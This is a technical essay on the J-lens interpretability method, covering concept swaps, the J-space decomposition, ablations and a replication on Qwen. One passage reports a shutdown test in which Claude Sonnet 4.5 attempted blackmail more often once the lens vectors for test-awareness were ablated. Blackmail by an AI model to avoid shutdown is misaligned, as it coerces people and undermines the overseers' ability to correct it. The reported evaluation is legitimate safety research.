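The average does not need many prompts. With ten, the lens already outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens, and Nanda describes the results from a single prompt as respectable. A 128-token prompt contains 8,256 pairs of a position with itself or a later position, so averaging within one prompt evidently provides much of the benefit.

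Including later positions seems to matter more. Nanda notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's own tests. In his example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Michael Jordan" but may well come up later in the sentence. He adds that, according to Gurnee and colleagues, even the restricted versions give more readable results than the logit lens in earlier layers, an advantage that these tests may not capture.

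### The tuned lens skips ahead

The tuned lens, an older method, also fits a linear map plus a constant for each layer. It uses regression to match each layer's readout to the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes it the best of the three lenses at predicting the model's output, but poor at finding intermediate steps.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a two-step question whose hidden step was "Mars" and answer was "red". They number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards.

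A simplified case shows how regression produces this. Suppose an activation contains an amount $x$ of "Mars", either 0 or 1, and later layers compute an amount $r$ of "red" that jumps from 0 to 1 as $x$ passes 0.5. In the data $r$ always equals $x$, so a regression from $x$ to the final layer gives "red" a weight of 1. But the gradient of $r$ is zero at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so the Jacobian gives "red" a weight of 0. If the model also passes $x$ unchanged to the final layer, the Jacobian gives "Mars" a weight of 1.

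Nanda explains the difference similarly. Regression captures whatever tends to follow when the model represents a concept, including the results of later computation. The gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger that computation. But the simplified case favours the gradient. If $r$ rose in proportion to $x$, the gradient would also connect "Mars" with "red", and only averaging over other contexts would weaken the connection.

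Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts, including two-step questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. Each prompt has a known intermediate that is in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked the intermediates highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and on a set about associations, but substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on the sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

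Choosing intermediates that differ from the output puts the tuned lens at a disadvantage, but a method that gives the answer instead of the steps is of little use for finding working variables. A more basic problem is that, in the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's linear map is almost the identity, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output comes from a constant that is the same for every input.

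### The J-space

A ranked list always has a top entry, even if the activation has little to do with words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore needed to measure how much of an activation the J-lens vectors account for. Checking whether the vectors can be combined to give the activation would not be enough, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and the vectors can typically be combined to give any activation.

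They solved this by limiting the number of vectors. Given an activation $h$, they look for amounts $a_w$ that minimise

$$\Bigl\lVert h - \sum_{w} a_w v_w \Bigr\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_w \ge 0, \;\; \text{at most } k \text{ of the } a_w \text{ nonzero}$$

The J-space is the set of all vectors that can be built in this way from at most $k$ J-lens vectors. With $k = 1$, it is a set of rays from the origin, one for each token. With $k = 2$, it also includes the flat wedge between each pair of rays. Despite its name, the J-space is not a linear subspace, because adding two of its points can give a point outside it.

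An activation's J-space component is the closest point to it in the J-space, and its non-J-space component is the rest. Finding the exact closest point would mean trying every set of $k$ tokens, so Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit, an approximate method that adds one vector at a time and adjusts the amount of each as it goes.

They usually set $k$ to 25 or less. They chose this limit by adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this took a median of about 25 vectors. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who also commented on the work, suspect that this overstates the number of separate ideas, because several tokens can describe one object or scene. A test with long lists of unrelated words supports this view. At any comma, about six of the words read so far were among the top 25 tokens in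 at least one middle layer, but only one or two were in the top 25 of any single layer.

The J-lens therefore also uses sparsity, but in a different role. SAE training chooses directions so that few are active at a time. The J-lens takes its directions from gradients and uses sparsity only to limit how many of them describe one activation. This is closer to basis pursuit, which starts with a known dictionary. How often spiders appear in the text does not directly affect the "spider" vector. The "short" vector cannot absorb "starts with S" to reduce a sparsity penalty, because no penalty applies when the directions are computed.

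The decomposition can still fail in some of the same ways as SAEs. Because it minimises squared error, it may omit a small but important component from the $k$ vectors in favour of larger ones. Tokens such as "spider" and "spiders" have overlapping vectors, so the method may split one concept between them or assign it all to one. Both faults affect the list for a particular activation, not the J-lens vectors themselves.

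### Swapping two concepts

To test whether the model uses a J-lens vector, Gurnee and colleagues exchange one concept for another. Let $v_s$ be the vector for the source concept, such as "spider", and $v_t$ the vector for the target, such as "ant". They put the two side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$ and calculate

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\bigl(\sigma(c) - c\bigr)$$

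$V^{\dagger}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, gives the two coordinates that bring a combination of the vectors as close as possible to $h$. The function $\sigma$ swaps these coordinates.

Take an activation with three entries:

$$v_s = (1, 0, 0), \quad v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0), \quad h = (2, 0.8, 5)$$

Both vectors are zero in the third entry, so they only account for the first two entries of $h$. Those entries are $1.4\,v_s + 1\,v_t$, so the coordinates are $(1.4, 1)$. Swapping the coordinates gives $1\,v_s + 1.4\,v_t = (1.84, 1.12, 0)$, and restoring the third entry of $h$ gives the patched activation $(1.84, 1.12, 5)$.

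The readout scores, which are the dot products of $h$ with the two vectors, are 2 and 1.84. Both are larger than the coordinates because the vectors overlap, so each score includes some of the other vector's amount. Moving the full score of 2 from $v_s$ to $v_t$ would count the overlap twice and add too much of the target, an error the pseudoinverse avoids.

Swapping the source and target coordinates has no effect on an activation where both are zero, whereas steering adds the target concept whether or not the source is present. So when a swap changes the answer as predicted, the source's vector must have been at least partly present in the activation. When a swap fails, the model may not be using the concept, or it may represent it along a different direction.

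The edit also leaves much of the original concept in place. In the web-spinning prompt, any part of the vectors for "spiders" or "web" that is orthogonal to both "spider" and "ant" is unchanged. Nanda expects errors in the vectors to matter more for edits than for readouts. If a J-lens vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction the model uses, subtracting the component along that vector removes only 64% of the concept and also disturbs other concepts that overlap with the error.

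### Why a stored concept might be a word

The procedure shows what a J-lens vector does, but not why the model would use it for anything except outputting the word. Nanda's commentary gives an argument from first principles, starting with the need to store intermediate results.

Large models can do two or three steps of arithmetic in a single pass through the layers. The natural way to compute (3 + 4) × 2 is to work out 7 first. Like "spider" in the web-spinning prompt, 7 is in neither the input nor the output, so the residual stream has to carry it to the later layers. If the model represents concepts as directions, it should have a direction for 7.

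This is the most secure part of the argument, although some questions that seem to require two steps may not. Nanda's own counterexample is a question asking for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The direction for "Paris" may be roughly the sum of a general "French" direction and a "capital city" direction. A model could then find both in parallel and add them, without using "France" as an intermediate step. He thinks the swap experiments make this unlikely for Claude, but it may explain some of his results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

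The next claim is that widely used concepts have one shared direction. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up "basketball", "Chicago" and other facts at the name itself, before the text shows which of them will be needed. Later computation may need "basketball" to answer a question, predict the name of a stadium or finish a news story. Other players' names should also lead to the same concept. If 20 circuits can write "basketball" and 30 can read it, a separate direction for each pair would require 600 directions instead of one. Nanda compares this sharing with well-organised code, in which different parts of a program communicate through a common interface.

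He also gives an exception. If only one circuit produces a concept and only one reads it, they don't need to use the shared direction. A working variable can therefore be essential to one computation but missing from the J-space.

### Do many circuits read these directions?

Gurnee and colleagues looked for shared directions in the model's weights. They fed single directions into the next MLP layer and compared the size of its output with the size for random directions. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. The directions that individual neurons write to produced outputs about as large as random directions did.

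Some of this follows from how the lens computes its vectors. The Jacobian gives more weight to directions that the later layers respond to strongly, and the next MLP is one of those layers. So a J-lens vector would tend to do well on this test even if its token were unrelated to any concept the model stores.

A comparison among SAE latents avoids most of the problem. Gurnee and colleagues multiply a latent's decoder direction by $W_U J_\ell$ to get a score for every token. The latent's J-lens kurtosis measures how far a few of these scores stand out from the rest. Scores that follow a bell curve have an excess kurtosis of zero. A latent for numeric constraints reached 20.9, and its top tokens were forms of the word "limit". A latent for the variable in a countdown loop in code had 0.3, and its top tokens were unrelated to loops. SAE training did not involve the lens, and kurtosis ignores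 the overall size of the scores.

The next MLP also responded most strongly to the latents with the highest kurtosis, while its response to the bottom half stayed near the random level. The high-kurtosis latents connected to more neurons as well. Gurnee and colleagues took equal numbers of latents from six bands of kurtosis and, for each neuron, found the latent that best matched its input weights. By chance, each band would have the best match for a sixth of the neurons. In the early part of the middle layers, the top 1% of latents by kurtosis had the best match for up to 42% of neurons, and the bottom half had it for 6%.

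This is fairly good evidence that many components read from word-like directions. But it comes from the weights alone, and a neuron whose weights match a direction may rarely be active when the concept is present. Strong connections also don't show that the components use the direction for different purposes, which Nanda's argument requires. Tests that make the same swap under several questions address this more directly.

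### Why sayable concepts?

Even if a concept has a shared direction, that direction need not be related to the output vocabulary. Nanda finds it surprising that the two are related, and he offers two explanations.

One reason is that later computation can use a concept to output the word for it. For example, a model that has retrieved "basketball" will sometimes output that word. If the circuits that output the word read the same direction as the other circuits that use the concept, the gradient of the word's logit will identify that direction.

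The other explanation concerns training. The components that write information into the activations and those that read it must use the same direction, but almost any direction would work. On any given prompt, training may strengthen a somewhat arbitrary choice of direction. If these choices lean even slightly towards the output token's direction, their shared lean adds up over many prompts while the rest cancels out.

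Research on pretraining suggests that a model's hidden states can hold information before the model learns to express it in its output. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) took Pythia-1B after 1,000 steps of training and gave it the words "The keys to the cabinet". Its final hidden state favoured the wrong verb, "is", when decoded with the unembedding from that step, but favoured "are" when decoded with the unembedding from the end of training. Probes on Pythia-1B and the larger Pythia-6.9B could also recover whether the subject was singular or plural before the models' outputs reflected it. In small models trained from scratch, a higher learning rate for the unembedding closed this gap sooner.

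These experiments concern the final hidden state early in training and don't test the J-lens, but they make it unsafe to assume that a model can express in words everything it encodes. He and colleagues also describe how each training step moves the correct token's row of the unembedding towards the current hidden state. Words may therefore match stored concepts partly because training moves the words' unembedding rows towards the concepts.

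### From sayable to important

Nanda concludes from these steps that verbalisability is probably a better indicator of importance than sparsity. He also considers the J-lens closer to a causal method than most alternatives, because it estimates the effect of changing the activation.

The J-lens does estimate a causal effect, but only on one kind of output. A push along the "spider" vector makes the word "spider" more likely, so the vector matters for that output by construction. In the web-spinning prompt, we want to know the vector's effect on "8". The J-lens does not measure this effect, and averaging over prompts removes it by design. Arad and colleagues' output score has the same limitation.

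The inference from "sayable" to "important" therefore depends on whether the circuits for speech and for other computations read the same direction. If the circuits that retrieve a spider's number of legs read the same direction as the circuits that say "spider", an effect on one output is good evidence of an effect on the other. If they read different directions, the lens may find only the one used to say "spider". Only interventions on the model can show which is true, and the answer could differ from concept to concept.

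Verbalisability, like sparsity, needs some additional filtering. Some directions are easy to put into words but unimportant for the current task. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens when Claude was continuing a Spanish passage, and swapping it left the continuation in Spanish. Other directions have a sharp list of tokens only because the model is about to produce one of them. Gurnee and colleagues treat a latent as an output latent if the actual next token is among its ten highest J-lens tokens on more than 10% of its strongest activations. After they excluded these, at most about 15% of the SAE's latents passed their kurtosis threshold in any layer.

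A token's rank in the list also depends on the length of its unembedding vector, not only on its importance. If two tokens' vectors point in the same direction, the token with the longer vector gets the more extreme score. Nanda raises this possibility for Chinese prompts on which the lens showed English words. The model may be working in English, or English tokens may have longer unembedding vectors and so reach the top more often.

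Some directions matter but are hard to put into words. The loop-variable latent had almost the lowest kurtosis of those that Gurnee and colleagues describe, yet a model writing code may well need to keep track of that variable. Over ordinary text, keeping track of such details could have a larger average effect on the next token than "spider" does. If we measure importance by that average, we shouldn't expect verbalisability to track it. Nanda instead counts a concept as important if many tasks can draw on it. His claim is more plausible in that sense, because wide use is also his reason for expecting a shared direction.

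A direct test would rank one set of latents twice, once by kurtosis and once by how rarely they are active, and compare how well each ranking predicts the effect of ablating the latents on many tasks. The response of the next MLP is a reasonable substitute for that effect, but a layer can respond strongly to a direction without changing the final answer.

### More important concepts, and many more unimportant ones

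Nanda expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens, because the J-lens can only find concepts with a single-token name. He also expects SAEs to capture many more unimportant concepts and to be noisier.

The concession is compatible with his argument. Suppose, for example, that a prompt involves ten working variables. An SAE has 120 active latents, which include eight of the ten, and the J-lens gives 25 tokens, which include five of the ten. The SAE misses fewer variables, but only 7% of its latents are useful, compared with 20% of the tokens. A researcher who reads through both lists with no further information will find the J-lens more efficient. A researcher studying a particular output can rank the 120 latents by attribution, and may then recover variables that the vocabulary has no token for.

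The vocabulary has the greatest advantage when there is no output to filter by, as when a researcher wants to know what a model is representing partway through a long document. Nanda treats the J-lens as one approximation to the model's working memory, alongside SAEs and probes, rather than as the canonical one.

In the early middle layers, the next MLP responded more strongly to the SAE latents with the highest J-lens kurtosis than to the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these latents lie closer to the directions the model uses, because a latent, unlike a J-lens vector, doesn't have to correspond to a single token. If so, the vocabulary may be more useful for choosing among an SAE's directions than for replacing them.

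## Do vocabulary readouts find the variables the model uses?

Swapping the "spider" vector for "ant" changes Claude's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6, so whatever retrieves the number of legs must read at least part of that direction. If the vector only made Claude more likely to say "spider", the answer would stay at 8. But the result could be specific to this prompt, and a direction can influence an answer without being what the model mainly relies on. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the swap on larger sets of questions. They also split the model's representation of each concept into the part that J-lens vectors account for and the rest, and tested which part changes the answer.

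### Swapping the hidden step

The main set has 50 two-step factual questions, each with a known single-token intermediate. The researchers picked each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. A swap counted as a success only if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top prediction, which general damage to the model would rarely cause. Swaps succeeded on 54% of questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

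On all three models, swaps succeeded substantially more often with J-lens vectors than with logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors. On two-step questions, ablating the intermediate's J-lens vector also changed the output distribution about twice as much (in KL divergence) as ablating its logit-lens or tuned-lens vector.

Some individual cases are harder to explain away than the factual questions. Sonnet 4.5 continued "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" at every token position changed the ending to "the morning light", which also replaced the word before the rhyme. A vector that only promoted the word "light" would not obviously make "morning" more likely.

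Another prompt gave the model a history of choices between A and B that ended with A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. At the final full stop, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these between the two versions reversed the model's choice in both. Nanda found this case particularly convincing because he saw no reason for the full stop to encode "switch" if the model was only predicting the next token there.

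### Could the vector already contain the answer?

There is a simpler explanation for a successful swap. The "ant" vector might point slightly towards "6" and the "spider" vector slightly towards "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. In terms of the coordinates $c_s$ and $c_t$ of the source and target, the swap changes the activation by

$$h_{\text{patched}} - h = (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

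The J-lens score of "6" minus that of "8" therefore changes by

$$(c_s - c_t)\,(v_{\text{ant}} - v_{\text{spider}}) \cdot (v_6 - v_8)$$

apart from the effect of normalisation. If this is large, the edit inserts some of the answer along with the animal.

To test whether the intermediate worked only through a hidden piece of the answer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the intermediate and the answer separately, over different ranges of layers. If so, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier at the median. The plot of this comparison covers only successful swaps, so it does little to explain the 30% of cases that failed.

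The timing result also counts against the possibility that "France" and "Paris" are both expressions of a general "French" direction. If they were, Nanda reasons, swapping either one should work about equally well. In the layers where Claude has the intermediate but probably doesn't have the answer yet, swapping the intermediate works much better than swapping the answer.

Arithmetic provides a cleaner test, because the same number can play different roles. Sonnet 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 using the intermediate values 21 and 42. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 its top prediction, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The "63" vector therefore doesn't contain a fixed answer, which would have pushed the model towards the same number both times. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also produced the right result, 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

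The researchers checked the timing of the same calculation on Opus 4.5 without using J-lens vectors. They averaged activations over many prompts with a given intermediate value, and used the difference between two such averages as the edit. Changing 21 altered the answer only around layer 71 on their scale of 0 to 100, and changing 42 only around layer 79. The J-lens first shows each number strongly at these same depths, so the two methods agree on when the model uses each value.

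### One vector for many questions

Editing a shared variable should change the answer to every question that depends on it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several questions about the same thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. They then made the same edit for each question, replacing "France" with "China" in a band of middle layers. In this example, the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

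The full experiment used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and twelve swaps per question. Only 76 of the 192 swaps (40%) produced the intended answer. Doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101. Country swaps succeeded 42 times out of 48 at normal strength, and most of the other 34 successes were for months. Number-word swaps never succeeded. The evidence for a shared, word-like variable is therefore very good for countries and much weaker for the other categories.

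When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, with the intended one lower in its predictions. Swaps failed most often when the activation had a low cosine similarity with the source's J-lens vector before the edit. The edit is proportional to $c_s - c_t$, so it is small when the activation contains little of the source vector. Such a failure doesn't show that later layers would be unaffected by a larger component of the vector.

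The questions may also be harder to redirect than the two-step ones because they name the thing they ask about. If the model looks up facts about France as soon as it reads the word, as Nanda describes for Michael Jordan, it may retrieve some of them before the layers where the swap starts.

### Small components with large effects

Successful swaps show that J-lens vectors affect the answer, but another direction for the same concept might affect it just as much. To address this, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of concepts without the lens and then split each one in two.

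In the first experiment, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model replied to a request to talk about a concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then found the non-negative combination of 16 J-lens vectors that best matched the result. This combination, the J-space part, held only 6–7% of the variance. The task was to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. A swap counted as a success if the replacement item was among the model's top five predictions.

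The second experiment used 90 two-step questions. For each intermediate, such as "China", the researchers averaged activations over prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average across all intermediates. Here the J-space part was a combination of 25 J-lens vectors that accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance. Success meant the intended answer became the top prediction.

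| Direction swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else in the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values while swapping the rest of the representation. This prevents later layers from using the swapped part to write the replacement concept into the J-space. Most of the 28% disappeared, so the swapped part, though larger, seems to affect the answer mainly through the J-space.

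We would expect J-lens directions to do well in the naming experiment, because the J-lens finds directions that make the model say a word and the task is to say that word. The researchers also rescaled every edit to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so rescaling makes it nearly four times as large relative to the rest. The result therefore measures how sensitive the model is to each part, not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

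The two-step result is better evidence because the output is a different word from the concept. Gurnee and colleagues describe no such rescaling there. But 28% is almost half of 61%, so the rest of the representation also has a substantial effect. Holding the J-space fixed also leaves the model with evidence for the original intermediate at every layer and position. Some of the drop from 28% to 6% may come from this conflict rather than from blocking the route through the J-space.

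Even so, the split is strong evidence that variance is a poor guide to importance. An SAE trained on these activations would lower its reconstruction error far more by capturing the other 85–90% of "China" than by capturing the J-space part. So a latent could track mentions of China accurately and still point mostly along the part with the smaller effect on the answer.

A related experiment tested whether the model could report a concept inserted by researchers. The prompt told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought and asked what it noticed. When the "lightning" vector was added to the user's message, Claude reported lightning at the relevant point in its reply and did not write the word earlier. Inserting only the J-space part of a concept worked nearly as well as inserting its J-lens vector. Inserting the rest of the concept produced few correct reports, even at several times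 the strength.

### Removing the J-space

Swaps change one concept at a time. To test how much the model depends on the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position and removed the activation's component along each. They left alone the vectors for the model's ten most likely output tokens, so that the ablation would not simply prevent the model from outputting the answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

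Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. On ordinary text, most predictions changed much less. Those that did change often required the model to infer something about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist who named a species. The ablated model still wrote fluently, but gave a more generic continuation.

In tests on fourteen tasks, ablating the J-space barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar or finding an answer in a passage. But it reduced Sonnet 4.5's performance on analogies, ciphers, summaries, translation and sonnets to well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. This fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results, since the model can keep them in its written steps instead.

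The researchers interpret the pattern as a difference between flexible reasoning and automatic processing, but the tasks also differ in answer format. Most of the robust tasks offer a few options or a passage to copy from, while the fragile ones require the model to write its own answer. TriviaQA, whose trivia questions often need little more than recall, was among the fragile tasks, although multiple-choice knowledge questions were not. A small distortion may ruin an open-ended answer without changing which of four options the model ranks highest. Testing the same questions in both formats would help separate the two explanations.

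The role of a single concept's vector can also change with depth. In one experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied "France", and the model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Ablating the "France" vector in the later middle layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Ablating it in the earlier middle layers hardly affected the model when it had to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it had to name a different country. A similar-sized edit to another country's vector had a much smaller effect. This pattern held over 63 such items, so the model seems to use the concept in the earlier middle layers to rule out an answer. A test that only asked for the implied country would miss this use.

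### What Spanish is used for

The strongest limit on these results comes from the Spanish passages, where swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's reports and inferences but not the language it continued the text in. The J-lens showed the language's name about equally often whether or not the swap affected the task, so a word's appearance in the J-lens is not enough to show that the model is using that word's direction for the task at hand.

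Gurnee and colleagues applied this swap only to the tokens of the question. When the model continued the passage, its attention layers could still read the unedited Spanish text. So the experiment shows that the model did not need the edited variable to continue in Spanish, but the model may have used the same direction at other positions. A parallel test on line lengths edited every position, and the model still broke its lines in the same places.

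This makes Nanda's notion of importance look more reasonable. The J-lens finds variables that the model can use for many questions, and these seem to be the ones it can also report.

### A lens built from outputs

One objection is that J-lens vectors have large effects because researchers construct them from effects on the output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives the average first-order effect of a small push $\delta$ on a token's score as $v_w \cdot \delta$. For a push of fixed length, this effect is largest when $\delta$ points along $v_w$, so the J-lens vector $v_w$ is the direction that, averaged over contexts, raises that token's score most steeply.

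Some results come close to checking that the lens works as designed, such as changing "Soccer" to "Rugby" in a model that is about to name a sport. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the lens more narrowly, to describe what a direction disposes the model to say, which requires no claim about hidden reasoning.

The objection is much weaker against the two-step swaps, because the effect of "ant" on "6" enters the lens only as a negligible part of an average over unrelated text. J-lens vectors also tend to lie in directions that later layers amplify, so an edit along them may disturb the model more than an edit of the same size in another direction. Amplification could explain a large change in the output, but not why the new answer is "6", the number of legs on an ant.

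Speech and reasoning are harder to separate when the model writes a long response. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant that learned it would soon be shut down and had material to blackmail the executive responsible. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of responses in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

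Nanda points out that this may not reveal much about a hidden variable. If the edit stops the model from writing "this is a test", the model may behave differently just because that sentence is missing from the text it continues. He still expects a real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail even when it did not mention a test. At a rate of 29%, that would be about 52 responses. But edits that change a single next token are easier to interpret when the goal is to find working variables.

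### The replication on Qwen

The experiments above all used Anthropic's models. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to reproduce them on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They computed the lens from 25 prompts of 128 tokens and had to write new test questions that this weaker model could answer.

Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the detailed results are mixed. Swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model reported, and telling the model to hold a concept in mind had moderate success in making the concept appear in the lens. The tests with intermediates in another language worked both for reading the intermediate and for changing the answer, and the tests with misspelled words also replicated. The scores for word associations looked poor, but Nanda counts them as a success because the dataset accepted only one correct word and related words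 ranked much higher than others.

The result for two-step factual questions, the most important case, was ambiguous at best. Swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer was strictly better. One would expect this if Qwen finds "Paris" without first using "France", or if the "France" vector works partly because it resembles the "Paris" vector. Nanda suspects the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and contained too many pairs like "France" and "Paris". The poetry and arithmetic results failed to replicate, which he thinks could be due to mistakes in the experiment or the limits of the model.

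Those explanations are plausible, but the failures include the couplet and the arithmetic problem, which were some of the best evidence from Claude because a hidden answer seemed least likely to explain the swap in those cases. Until someone reproduces these results on another company's model, it is safer to treat the detailed account of intermediate steps as a finding about Claude. The existence of readable, causally relevant word directions has somewhat broader support.

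The team also found that, on ambiguous sentences, Qwen's lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" or "this sentence". Pushing the activation away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun, continue a rhyme or follow a hint to use wordplay. The tests used two hand-picked prompts per task, with 50 responses per prompt. Ablating the tokens instead of pushing against them had little effect, and steering at any single position did not work, so Nanda treats the causal claim as preliminary. If it holds, the lens can sometimes show what kind of processing the model is about to do, as well as the facts it is using.

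### Which SAE latents look like words?

J-lens kurtosis allows a more direct comparison between the two methods, because it scores SAE latents by the lens. For a latent with decoder direction $d$, let $s_w = v_w \cdot d$ be its J-lens score for token $w$. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these scores over the vocabulary, then

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{mean}\bigl((s_w - \mu)^4\bigr)}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

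The fourth power gives a few extreme scores a lot of weight. If the scores of 100,000 tokens follow a bell curve, raising five of them to 20 standard deviations above the mean increases $\kappa$ from 0 to about 7.6.

Most latents have low kurtosis, and at most about 15% in any layer pass the threshold. Gurnee and colleagues examined a dictionary of a million latents from the middle of Sonnet 4.5 and found that a large majority were unremarkable, with a long tail of word-like latents. The low-kurtosis latents they describe include one for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation and one for section headers in papers. These latents mostly represent details of syntax and formatting, like the bookkeeping latent in the earlier worked example.

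When active, the word-like latents were more strongly active than average. In the second half of the middle layers, they were also active less often, so rarity and verbalisability are related to some extent there. But almost every latent in an SAE is rarely active, so rarity alone could not have picked out this small group.

Attention, like the next MLP layer, favours the word-like latents. An attention head reads a vector at one position, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and adds the result at another position. Gurnee and colleagues scored each head by how much it enlarged a set of directions and how well it preserved the identity of each one, then selected the best 1% of heads for each set. The heads selected for J-lens vectors did clearly better on both measures than those for any other set. Among SAE latents, the heads for the highest-kurtosis group did best. Rotating all the J-lens vectors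 together removed their advantage. This rotation preserves the angles between the vectors, so the advantage depends on where they point in the model's space.

Disabling these heads left 67% of the top 25 J-lens tokens in the list at the worst-affected layers, while disabling random heads from the same layers left 86%. The model reported an inserted concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Its top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. The heads therefore seem to matter much more for moving J-space contents between positions than for ordinary prediction.

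These comparisons support using kurtosis to filter an SAE's latents. So does the amplification test, where the next MLP in the early middle layers amplifies the highest-kurtosis latents more than it amplifies the J-lens vectors. But the test feeds in each direction by itself, and a layer may respond differently when the rest of the activation is present.

Swapping filtered SAE latents on the same questions would be a more conclusive test, but Gurnee and colleagues report no such swap. The closest they come is a set of controls for an experiment on how vividly the model describes experiences. In these controls, they reduced the activation along its most active SAE directions by an amount equal in size to the J-space ablation. One version used only the half of the latents with the lowest kurtosis. But the experiment measured the style of a long response and did not exchange one concept for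 another.

Filtered units from a sparse dictionary can also carry a variable the model uses, as the successful replacement of Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows. That experiment used another model, a transcoder instead of an SAE, and units selected for one prompt, so its result cannot be compared with the 70% success rate. A fair comparison would take the 50 two-step questions, choose latents for each intermediate once by attribution and once by kurtosis, and make edits of equal size in the same layers. It would also need to report how often the SAE had no usable latent for the concept, since omitting those cases would overstate how well the latents work.

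## What vocabulary readouts miss

A fair comparison should penalize both an SAE that has no latent for a concept and a vocabulary readout that has no token for it. The 70% success rate comes from 50 two-step questions in which every hidden step was a single token, so the test could not reveal failures caused by a missing token. Nanda expects the J-lens to find fewer of the important concepts than an SAE does, and accepts this in return for a less cluttered list. Whether that is a good trade depends on which concepts are missing and why.

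### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has none for a word that the tokenizer splits. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails it could use for blackmail, the lens showed "black" and "ext", which a reader has to recognise as the starts of "blackmail" and, presumably, "extortion". On a question whose unstated step was photosynthesis, the closest token it showed was "phot". Gurnee and colleagues also suspect that some abstract concepts are spread over so many tokens that none stands out, even if the model represents each concept along a single direction.

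Fragments are even less useful for editing. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude answers "Russian". Swapping the vectors for the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" does not change the answer to "German".

The obvious repair is to compute a gradient for the whole word, but the probability of its second token depends on the first token already being in the text. The researchers instead built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. If $\mu_w$ is the average activation at the end of those passages, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over the passages for all words, the template is

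$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The inverse covariance gives less weight to high-variance directions. Suppose the average for "photosynthesis" differs from the overall mean by 5 along a direction with variance 100, and by 1 along a direction with variance 1. Ignoring $\lambda$, the template has components of 0.05 and 1, so it points mostly along the second direction.

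There is a mathematical reason to expect templates to resemble J-lens vectors. If activations were normally distributed and the probability of $w$ depended only on the activation, the average gradient of that probability would be proportional to the template, but neither condition holds exactly.

On 126 two-step questions whose hidden step was a word one to four tokens long, the J-lens did well on single-token words and much worse on longer ones. Averaging its scores over a word's tokens did not help. The template lens did about equally well at every length, and so did swapping templates. Exchanging the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven templates changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", and the reverse swap worked too.

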